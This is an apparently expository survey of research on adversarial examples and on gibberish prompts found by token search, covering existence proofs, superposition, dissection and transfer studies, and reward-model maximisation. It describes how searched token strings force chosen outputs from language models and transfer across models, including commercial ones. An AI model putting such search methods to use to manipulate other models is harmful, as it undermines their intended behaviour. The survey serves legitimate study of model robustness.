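*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled "Adversarial Spheres", studied a task with a known right answer. A network had to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues then started at random points and followed the gradient toward an error, staying on the same sphere so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

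They also proved that something like this must happen to any classifier that makes a few errors on this task. If it gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average, and an error rate of one in 10 million allows only about 0.23. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Errors packed into a small cap around one pole still reach close to the equator, and so close to almost everything. Any other arrangement brings them closer still.

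This looks like excellent support for the artifact reading, since the proof makes no reference to what the network learned. But Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, and there they could inspect the learned rule. Its boundary between the spheres is the set of points where

Σ αᵢ·zᵢ² = 1,

with z a rotated copy of the input. The rule is perfect if each of the 500 learned numbers αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them lay outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. For a typical point the wrong numbers average out, and a search finds the rare points where they don't.

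In this case, dimension and divergence together explain the adversarial examples. The network learned a rule that was wrong in most directions, and ordinary testing missed this because the dimension was so high. The same network, trained on a continuous supply of new points, got all 500 numbers right and had no adversarial examples. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it at a perfect solution and trained it further, errors reappeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while making the worst case worse.

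They did not find the same tight relationship on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of digits whose average distance from a digit was 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. So a much more robust network was geometrically possible than the one training produced.

### When adversarial examples are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result without assuming that the data lie on spheres. They treat an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already, or a change of length ε can move it into another class, with probability at least

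1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for over 99.9% of them. That change is small for a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, because the cube then measures about 55 from corner to corner.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. If each of those 3,072 values used only half its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about changes shorter than about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point. It might not apply to a classifier that could answer "don't know", although an attacker could still alter good images to get that answer.

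Shafahi and colleagues doubt that dimension is the main cause. They imagined enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the unavoidable part of the vulnerability only scales with the size of the image. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with 3,072 values each. Classifiers for the photographs were much easier to fool, though the dimensions were nearly equal. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' greater complexity. They call the question of whether such vulnerability is inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

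Other theorems need fewer conditions on the classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses limits that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Such a network has learned nothing, so the mere existence of an adversarial example can't be evidence of a faulty concept. This is probably the strongest theoretical point for the artifact reading, but the examples that a search finds in trained networks may have a different cause.

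Most of these theorems also concern small changes to an input that already has a right answer. A token search that starts from a row of placeholders has no such input to change, so the theorems support the argument about gibberish prompts mainly by analogy.

### Patterns that predict but that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to find what a search exploits in trained networks. A *feature*, in their sense, is any number f(x) computed from an input x. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the right label on average:

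E[y·f(x)] > 0.

A feature is *robust* if it stays useful after the worst small change an attacker could make. Some features are useful but not robust, because they predict the label on ordinary images but a small change reverses them. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including these.

In their main experiment, the one that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes, they altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until a trained classifier put it in a chosen wrong class, and then they labeled the picture with that class. To a person, every label looked wrong. They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones:

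| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal test pictures |
|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because all pictures of one true class got the same wrong label there. The new classifier would have learned the wrong answer from anything a person could see in them. It must have learned from the alterations, so the search had inserted patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

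*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the journal Distill, showed that visible features account for part of the result with random labels. A simple classifier restricted to robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labeled pictures. With fixed labels it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so Goh considered the fixed-label result better supported.

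Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, kept only the training pictures it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels, and trained a new network on those. The new network scored 49.7% on the normal test. He concluded that the labels leak information about the network that assigned them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They accepted that one network was passing its features to another, but pointed out that this could only help on real pictures if the features were useful there, rather than meaningless quirks of the original network.

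Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found examples of that kind. He searched for changes to a picture that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still answered correctly. The changed pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Pictures from the standard search fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the training experiment with fixed labels, training on his pictures gave 2.5% accuracy on the normal test, and training on the standard ones gave 23.7%.

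Nakkiran also produced bugs in a network trained to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, a task with no hidden patterns to find. A tenth of the training labels were wrong, and after the network had memorized them, a tiny change to almost every test image was enough to change its answer. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that do from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

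The inputs a search finds depend on its method, and you can't tell which kind an input is by looking at it. The standard search found meaningful patterns even though nobody had designed it to look for them. This is evidence that learned concepts diverge from human meaning, at least for images.

It is less clear how foreign the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things that people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relied too heavily on noses would have a flawed but hardly alien concept of a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful more broadly, arguing that truly useful features should be enough to learn good general representations from.

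### Features that share neurons

Recent work suggests that a network can have sensible features and still be easy to fool, because of how it stores them. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature a direction in its internal activity and lets the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this *superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, note that the language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 internal dimensions from which to score over 128,000 tokens. If feature i is active with strength aᵢ along direction vᵢ, then reading feature j from the total activity h gives

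vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but a search can find an input that activates many of them slightly. If 1,000 features are each active at 0.1 and each overlap with feature j by 0.03, they add 3 to its reading, even if feature j is absent. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

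Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that stored 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only whether such training reduces superposition, and an indirect measure suggested that it does. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they don't claim to have shown that. Superposition could also explain Ilyas and colleagues' result, since an attack that works by interference would contain mixtures of useful features that a new network could learn from.

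Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between features to predict the best attack on a small network. Attacks found by search pointed in almost the same direction as the prediction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations in the training data influenced which features overlapped. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, though other causes exist.

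Both papers used synthetic data and images, so applying their account to gibberish prompts is a guess, though a plausible one, since a string of unrelated fragments might weakly activate many features. On this account, the network could have a good concept of a dog but a noisy way of reading it. This seems to fit the artifact interpretation, but a system that maximized the reading would still be rewarded for noise, because interference raises the reading just as effectively as dogs do.

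### Artifacts that carry information

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can be a by-product and still be useful for prediction. The two readings leave out this possibility because they assume that a pattern is either something real that the model has noticed or a meaningless by-product. One of his examples is lens flare, the streaks and spots that bright light makes inside a camera. Nothing in the scene looks like the flare, but it is good evidence that the sun is near the frame. Another is the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear when a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump. These ripples show where the jump is, even though they aren't in the original signal.

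Buckner connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words equally well, but generalizing with "grue" would lead us to expect the remaining emeralds to be blue. Goodman asked what entitles us to generalize with "green" instead. A network's features raise the same question, because success on past examples doesn't show which features are safe to rely on in new cases.

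This limits what we can conclude from Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. The experiment shows that the hidden patterns predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but a lens flare would also predict the label "sun". Whether a pattern is an artifact matters once something optimizes for it, because a flashlight can produce a flare without the sun. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of artifacts in deep learning to make this distinction, but he only sketches some directions for one.

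### Transfer and search

Existence proofs consider one function at a time, so they can't explain why a bad input for one model is often bad for another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that this transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that such inputs are quirks of a single network. Chance is a poor explanation for it, at least for images. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a deep network and then tried the same pictures on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Nakkiran's 0.8% gives a rough idea of how often bad inputs transfer when the search for them avoids whatever the networks have in common.

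Something shared must therefore be responsible, but it could be similar weights, hidden patterns in the data or a similar arrangement of overlapping features. Of these, only the hidden patterns would clearly be a truth about the world that people had missed. The same question arises for unnatural text, where laboratory results on transfer are more mixed.

None of these results makes bad inputs harmless, either. The network that sorted points between two spheres would have passed any realistic test based on random samples, yet a gradient search from a typical point soon reached an error. Shafahi and colleagues mention that bad inputs might exist but be too hard to compute. That seems unlikely to protect language models much, since token search with access to the gradient already finds such strings after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

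## Laboratory studies that take unnatural prompts apart

Several groups have directly studied what particular strings do inside particular models, which existence proofs don't show. They recorded which parts of a network a string activates, deleted and swapped its tokens, and tried it on other models. Some of their results suggest that unnatural prompts are ordinary hints surrounded by noise, while others suggest that these prompts work differently from ordinary text.

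### Different units, similar answers

Kervadec and colleagues, who found the Antarctica template, compared searched templates with human-written ones on OPT-1.3b and a smaller model of the same family. OPT-1.3b answered 28.8% of questions correctly on average with the human templates and 46.1% with the searched ones, even though the searched ones had far higher perplexity. When the search could use any vectors as input, including ones that match no token, accuracy rose to 58.0%.

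These figures probably exaggerate how much better gibberish works. The search tuned each template on up to 1,000 examples of its task, while people wrote theirs without that feedback. The human figure is also an average over several paraphrases per task, and using the same examples to choose the best paraphrase would presumably have narrowed the gap.

The internal measurements are harder to dismiss. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units that respond to patterns in the text and influence the next token. Kervadec and colleagues measured how much the units activated by two templates for the same task overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. Templates of the same kind scored between 33 and 66, while templates of different kinds scored between 13 and 26. In OPT-1.3b, the correlation between activating similar units and giving the same answers was 0.60 for two human templates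 and 0.61 for two searched ones, but only 0.13 for a human template and a searched one. So a searched template can give the same answers as a human one without activating similar units.

Kervadec and colleagues then looked for the words in Wikipedia that most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. The units typical of human templates responded to words such as "why" and "does". In the smaller model, the units typical of searched templates often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". They tentatively suggest that only natural prompts use a linguistic part of the network, and that training accidentally created a separate route for unnatural ones.

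That suggestion rests on just four units per model that met the criteria for searched token templates, though looser criteria gave similar results. The difference also shrank as model size increased. In OPT-1.3b, the units typical of searched templates responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher.

A low overlap might also arise simply because a string full of code fragments activates units that respond to code. All the human templates were plain English, so the experiment included no unusual but meaningful text, such as the same question in French or written as a program. Without that comparison, it is hard to distinguish a separate route to the answer from a normal response to strange input.

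Kervadec and colleagues also ran the search on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The token templates it found scored 0% in nearly all cases. This is expected, since an untrained network hasn't learned which continent a place is on, but it means that these templates depend on something the model learned, unlike the adversarial examples that theorists have proved to exist in image networks with random weights.

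### Fillers, keywords and the last token

A year later, much of the same group examined the strings themselves and found them less strange. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia. They then searched for ten-token strings that made the model write exactly the same continuation, and kept the 208 that succeeded.

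The experimenters deleted tokens from each string for as long as the continuation stayed the same. Of the 208 strings, 73.2% could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the tokens that remained. The search has to fill ten positions even when fewer would produce the same continuation, so some of the junk is probably there only because the length was fixed.

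The last token could almost never be deleted. Neighboring tokens inside the strings mostly form pairs that never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by a string's last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies", ends in "they", and makes the model continue with "attack the body's own tissues". The string's words seem related to the continuation once we know what it is.

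Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. About three quarters of the prompt tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some were *fillers*, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, though deleting them changed the continuation. Others were *keywords*, which had few substitutes, and these tended to be related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

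Some swaps changed the output sensibly. One string containing "Phoenix" produced a phrase about the largest city in Arizona, and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" made it about the largest city in Canada. But the overall effect was modest. When a swap changed a single word of the continuation, the token swapped in was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

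The study's four authors also labeled the tokens that seemed important to them. Those they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63.3% of the time, whereas four coin tosses all match only 12.5% of the time. But the annotators were experts who could see the continuation while they labeled, so the result shows that people can make some sense of a string once they have seen its continuation, which is much easier than predicting its effect from the string alone.

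Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found looser links between prompts and outputs. They searched for 20-token strings that would make Vicuna and LLaMA-2, two families of chat models, produce sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and lines from office emails. The strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word occurs in the target sentences. Strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". Naming the kind of text apparently makes the models more likely to produce it, and a person might write a prompt the same way.

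These results favor the artifact reading, which predicts recognizable fragments with filler around them. Rakotonirina and colleagues strengthened the case by applying the same tests to the original Wikipedia passages. More than 99% of the passages could be shortened without changing the continuation, by an average of 61% of their tokens. The remaining text often looked like a telegram or an unstructured list. As with the unnatural prompts, the last token mattered most, and the passages contained both keywords and fillers.

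But this result also gives some support to the divergence reading. If a model can continue a passage in the same way after most of the passage's grammar is removed, it may rely on a simpler representation of language than people do. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest this, and compare it with image classifiers that rely on superficial patterns. The strings would then be clear examples of how the model processes all text, including text that people understand.

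### Internal states that a classifier can separate

In a 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues examined prompts for 17 openly available models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens, to see exactly which words the search chose. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search found a string ending in "raking pinched waved glanced dancers." Removing the final full stop from this string changed the model's output about six times as much as removing any other token. The full stop was also the most influential token in the natural sentence, but there "Tom" came much closer to matching its influence.

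The study's main question was whether the models represent searched and natural prompts differently. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a few of the activity features that differed most between the two kinds at the prompt's last token. It distinguished searched prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. The same method did little better than chance at distinguishing randomly generated prompts from natural ones, which is puzzling, since random prompts should look at least as odd as searched ones. If that control is sound, the classifier was detecting something more specific than gibberish.

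A classifier can detect differences that the model doesn't use. Melamed and colleagues therefore set the most distinctive features to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. They expected this to change the predictions more for searched prompts, because earlier studies had found such prompts more sensitive to changes in their tokens. In most layers, however, it changed the predictions about equally for both kinds of prompt, and more than setting random features to zero did.

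This is the most direct causal test of the separate-route idea in these studies, and it gave the idea little support. The features that mark a prompt as unnatural seem to matter about as much for processing natural text as for processing unnatural prompts, although the difference was larger in the first and last layers of some models. The test isn't conclusive, because a separate route might depend on features that are less distinctive on average, or on combinations of features.

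Melamed and colleagues also translated the activity at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. In chat models, the predictions for a natural prompt and its searched counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply near the end. In models without chat training, they tended to differ from the start and also converged late. So the two prompts do not immediately lead to the same state, the way two spellings of a word might. They may still express roughly the same content in different ways until the model selects a token.

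### How easily the strings break

Unnatural prompts usually stop working after a small edit. Cherepanova and Zou found that over 70% of successful prompts failed when one randomly chosen token was deleted or replaced, though in their introduction they report a failure rate above 80% for deletion. Over 90% failed when two or more tokens were changed.

This is consistent with the finding that most strings can lose a token. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for *any* token whose loss did no harm, while Cherepanova and Zou removed one at random. If 73.2% of strings can lose an average of 2.6 tokens, about 1.9 of every ten tokens are removable, so a random deletion would do damage roughly 80% of the time.

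Some of this brittleness probably comes from compression. After deletion, the Wikipedia passages still had about 15 tokens and the searched strings about 8. A ten-token string that has the same effect as a 39-token passage can lose few tokens before it stops working. The search also doesn't reward strings for still working after an edit, whereas people write with enough redundancy to be understood despite typos and inattentive reading. An abbreviation is more brittle than the full phrase even though it means the same thing.

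Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues compared searched strings with the prompts those strings imitated, many of which were also short. Replacing individual tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word generally changed the output more for the searched strings. This contradicted the researchers' guess that only a few relevant words in those strings affected the output.

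Melamed and colleagues reached a different conclusion about filler than Rakotonirina and colleagues, partly because the two groups measured different things. Rakotonirina and colleagues counted a token as deletable if the model's most likely continuation stayed the same without it. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of many possible answers, which can shift without changing the most likely one. A token that is deletable by the first measure may therefore still have some effect.

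The results on word order are also mixed. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiment, shuffling either searched strings or shortened natural passages removed nearly all resemblance to the target continuation. In the evil-twins study, searched prompts for the Pythia models were less sensitive to order than natural ones, those for Mistral were more sensitive, and those for Vicuna showed no clear difference. Sensitivity to order therefore does not seem to be a general mark of unnatural prompts.

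### Which strings work on other models

Melamed and colleagues also gave other models 100 strings they had found with Vicuna, and GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original, readable prompt. Google's Gemini Pro got the maximum score on 75 of the strings, slightly more than Vicuna itself, which got it on 71. GPT-4 got it on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36.

Gemini Pro responded well to these strings, which is evidence against the idea that they work by exploiting accidents of Vicuna's weights. But the search started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, so the strings began as readable text, and many still contain large pieces of it, such as "data model for a driver on a". A capable model might have recognized the request from these pieces, as a patient person could.

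Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made a more careful test of transfer. They searched for garbled versions of a text that two small models could translate back into the original. Then they gave the garbled text to five other models and asked questions about it in plain English. One set of 100 texts described companies and people that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. These are the average shares of correct answers from the five models:

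| Text the model received | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Garbled by search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Original words shuffled, with symbols inserted | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The search began with the shuffled text, so that is the important comparison. The search recovered about 59% of the accuracy lost to shuffling on the invented facts, and about 44% on the arithmetic. GPT-4o, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, scored 0.88 on garbled facts and 0.61 on shuffled ones, so the search had improved the text for a much larger model than the two small ones it used.

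It is less clear that the improvement involves a nonhuman language. The garbled strings keep many of the original words. For example, the text "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" became a string in which "stock", "price", "last", "Inc.", "week" and "20%" appear in that order, with junk between them. The search may have partly unscrambled the shuffled words. When Duan and colleagues started without the original words and barred the search from using them, the results were much worse.

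The researchers tried to rule out the simplest explanation, that the models just pick out keywords. They kept the 70% of tokens that most influenced a model's output and dropped the rest. Four models then scored between 0.12 and 0.25 on the arithmetic, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 for the garbled versions. But dropping tokens can remove information that the problem needs. One of their examples concerns seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14. The shortened version omits the 14, so nobody could work out the total number of arms, while the garbled version contains all three numbers. The models may have scored low more because numbers were missing than because keywords are not enough.

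Duan and colleagues found a related result in training. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, garbled the instructions and left the answers unchanged. Models trained on these pairs followed normal instructions about as well as models trained on the readable versions, and won between 47% and 52% of direct comparisons with them, depending on the model. On a broad set of benchmarks, Llama-3-70B averaged 0.748 after training on garbled instructions, 0.760 after readable ones and 0.627 after random tokens.

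The paper's title alludes to Ilyas and colleagues' work on images, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. In the strictest image test, the visible content of each picture pointed to the wrong answer, whereas the garbled instructions still contain readable keywords that fit the answers. A similar test for text would need strings whose readable words suggest one answer while the rest of the string suggests another.

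Duan and colleagues' experiment with a larger set of arithmetic problems comes closer to isolating the effect of the garbled text. Models trained on garbled problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, while models trained on the readable versions solved 20.6%. So the garbled text has regularities that a model can learn, though these might only be patterns produced by this particular search method, such as symbols it often inserts.

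The measured transfer is evidence against the idea that each string depends entirely on accidents of one network. It doesn't show that models share nonhuman concepts, because the strings also contain English words that the models have in common. An earlier study that Rakotonirina and colleagues discuss found that the strings that transfer best contain a larger share of English words, as we would expect if those words were responsible for most of the transfer.

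### Adding a preference for readable text

If unnatural prompts are mainly hints surrounded by noise, some readable prompts should work nearly as well. Nando Tezoh and colleagues built a sampler that finds such prompts. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", although the real question was about Wimbledon titles. So even the readable prompt works partly by combining hints, and it looks rather like a string found by automated search, with better grammar.

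Ordinary token search with the same preference for readable text produced gibberish when it started from a random string ("pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for Federer). Starting from readable text made its prompts far more fluent and its results broadly comparable with the sampler's, though the model was less confident in the answer than with the real question. This suggests that some gibberish is a failure of the search. Readable prompts that work reasonably well exist, but a program that changes one token at a time has trouble reaching them from a random string.

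In the evil-twins study, Melamed and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Penalizing improbable text made the strings less odd but also less faithful to the prompts they imitated. They also removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens from the search, leaving only pieces of common English words, and surprisingly saw no significant change in how well the strings worked. The foreign letters and symbols that make unnatural prompts look strange were apparently not necessary.

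Gibberish can make a model more likely to produce a given text than a readable prompt can. On LLaMA-2, Cherepanova and Zou's successful strings made their target text more probable than a plain request to repeat it did. On Vicuna, which has had more training on conversations, the plain request worked better for the Wikipedia, news and email texts. Gibberish may therefore have less of an advantage over a plain request when a model is good at following instructions.

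### Shared meaning or a separate route

The keyword and transfer results suggest that models extract roughly the meaning a person would, despite the noise. The separate activations and the brittleness suggest otherwise, but the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A noisy hint would also activate unusual units, and small changes would easily stop a short string without redundancy from working, even if it meant something ordinary.

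The evidence for a separate route is weaker where researchers have tested it. Disabling the features that distinguish searched prompts did not affect those prompts much more than natural ones. Many of the strings' apparent peculiarities, including the fillers and the dominance of the last token, also appeared in Wikipedia passages. Cherepanova and Zou also found that they could make models produce a random sequence of tokens less than 3% of the time, compared with 30% to 71% for Wikipedia sentences. The search succeeds mainly when the target text is already probable under the model.

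Still, hints don't explain everything. We don't know why a particular filler can be replaced with hundreds of substitutes but not removed, or why the templates Kervadec and colleagues found by search agree with human ones while activating such different units. A proponent of the divergence reading could argue that the recognizable words set the topic while the unexplained remainder makes the output so reliable. None of these studies cleanly separates the two contributions.

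These studies also can't show what a search would find if it maximized a learned concept. Their searches all force an output or preserve a text that a person chose, which strongly favors human keywords. Without such a text as the target, the results might be much less recognizable.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

Most of this work used models that were small or old even when the studies appeared. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters in Kervadec and colleagues' study, 3 billion in Melamed and colleagues' internal measurements, and 12 billion in Rakotonirina and colleagues' study. Duan and colleagues tested whether prompts transferred to larger models, including GPT-4o, but did not search for prompts on those models. One reason is the computing time required. Finding the strings for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia took about 600 hours of graphics-processor time, and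 the deletion, replacement and shuffling tests took another 1,500.

The trends with size are not consistent enough to extrapolate. The internal difference between human and searched templates was smaller in the larger OPT model. Cherepanova and Zou's search for Wikipedia sentences succeeded less often on the larger LLaMA-2 model (30% compared with 40%) but slightly more often on the larger Vicuna. The finding that strings contain useless tokens may apply less well to current models, nearly all of which have instruction training. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 86% of the strings for Pythia-12B but only 27% of those for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in their set with such training.

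No 2026 study seems to repeat these dissections on a much larger model. *BayesPrompt*, from August 2026, used a model with 1 billion parameters. Batorski and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but used readable prompts unrelated to the task. They found that such prompts transfer poorly, and they attribute the prompts' success to quirks of a particular model and benchmark. But on their largest model, a single irrelevant prompt used for all seven benchmarks did as well as prompts chosen separately for each, so the quirks can't all be specific to one benchmark.

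*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) addresses another gap, the lack of tests with human readers. It rewrites texts in a compressed form called BabelTele, which gives up human readability, and finds that this form has much higher perplexity than the originals or ordinary summaries. Perplexity doesn't show whether a person could understand a text, so the study also compares how well people and models answer questions about the texts. The same comparison would be useful for Duan and colleagues' strings, many of which a determined reader could probably decipher.

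## Searches for the inputs that learned measures of quality rate highest

The fragility argument concerns a different kind of search, for the input that a learned score ranks highest. Researchers first tried this on images.

### Images that maximize a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would assign to a given class with high confidence. They used networks trained to classify either ImageNet photographs or MNIST digits. The search found images that people could not recognize but that the networks classified with up to 99.99% confidence. For example, a network labeled white static a lion. They found such images both by following the gradient and by using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the network's confidence score. The evolutionary method needs only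 these scores, so hiding a network's internals would not prevent such a search.

The 99.99% is easy to misread. A classifier divides its confidence among the classes on its list:

P(lion) = exp(z_lion) / Σ exp(z_k), summed over all classes k,

where z_k is the network's raw score for class k. With 1,000 classes, the confidence in "lion" reaches 99.99% once its raw score is about 16 higher than each of the others, even if it is low in absolute terms. Static is not on the list. The figure therefore means that, by the network's measure, the static is more like a lion than like a teapot or a bus. It doesn't mean that the static is an outstanding lion.

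Maximizing the raw score itself avoids this problem, but to get something recognizable instead of noise, researchers still have to add a preference for natural-looking images, most often a penalty for roughness:

x* = argmax [ f(x) − λ·R(x) ].

Here f(x) is the raw score, R(x) measures how sharply neighboring pixels differ, and λ sets how much roughness counts against an image. Suppose some static scores 30 with a roughness of 100, and a smooth picture of a dog scores 25 with a roughness of 10. The static ranks higher if λ is zero, but the dog ranks higher if λ is above 0.056.

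Both sides cite the recognizable pictures. Those who consider the noise an artifact point out that a roughness penalty contains no information about dogs and would produce a blank square on its own, so the dog must come from the network. The method can also reveal things that are hard to see in ordinary examples. The photographs that most strongly activate one unit suggest that it detects clouds against the sky, but the optimized image suggests that it responds to fluffy things in general, including ropes. The argument about the dog is weaker when a second network trained on photographs takes the place of the roughness penalty, because that network could have supplied the dog.

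Those who think that learned concepts diverge from ours reply that a person chose the penalty. The network itself scores the static higher, and a search that used only the network's score would end at static. Both claims are correct, so the implications for safety depend on whether anything like the penalty would constrain an AI's choices.

### The answers that reward models score highest

For text, the natural score to maximize is that of a reward model. It learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, usually giving each answer a score r such that

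P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Only differences in score matter. An answer that scores 5 points higher than another should win over 99% of comparisons.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model. The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, which meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because they tried every token, we know that these really are the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which no search over longer strings can guarantee. Two reward models from the same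 developer gave these results:

| Reward model | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | "Hitler", "murderers", "ransomware", various slurs |
| 3 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.2 | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" | ".assertFalse" and other code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

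The highest-scoring answers make sense, even the oddest, "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. Meaningless code fragments are near the bottom of one list, where a person would put them.

The more serious errors involve ordinary words. Both reward models gave very low scores to some names for minority groups, which is clearly not what the developers wanted. When Christian and colleagues searched for the two-token answer that the smaller model scored lowest, they got a string containing "Jews", whether the question asked for the greatest thing or the worst. They suggest that such names occur disproportionately often in the answers that raters rejected, so the reward models learned to mark down the names themselves.

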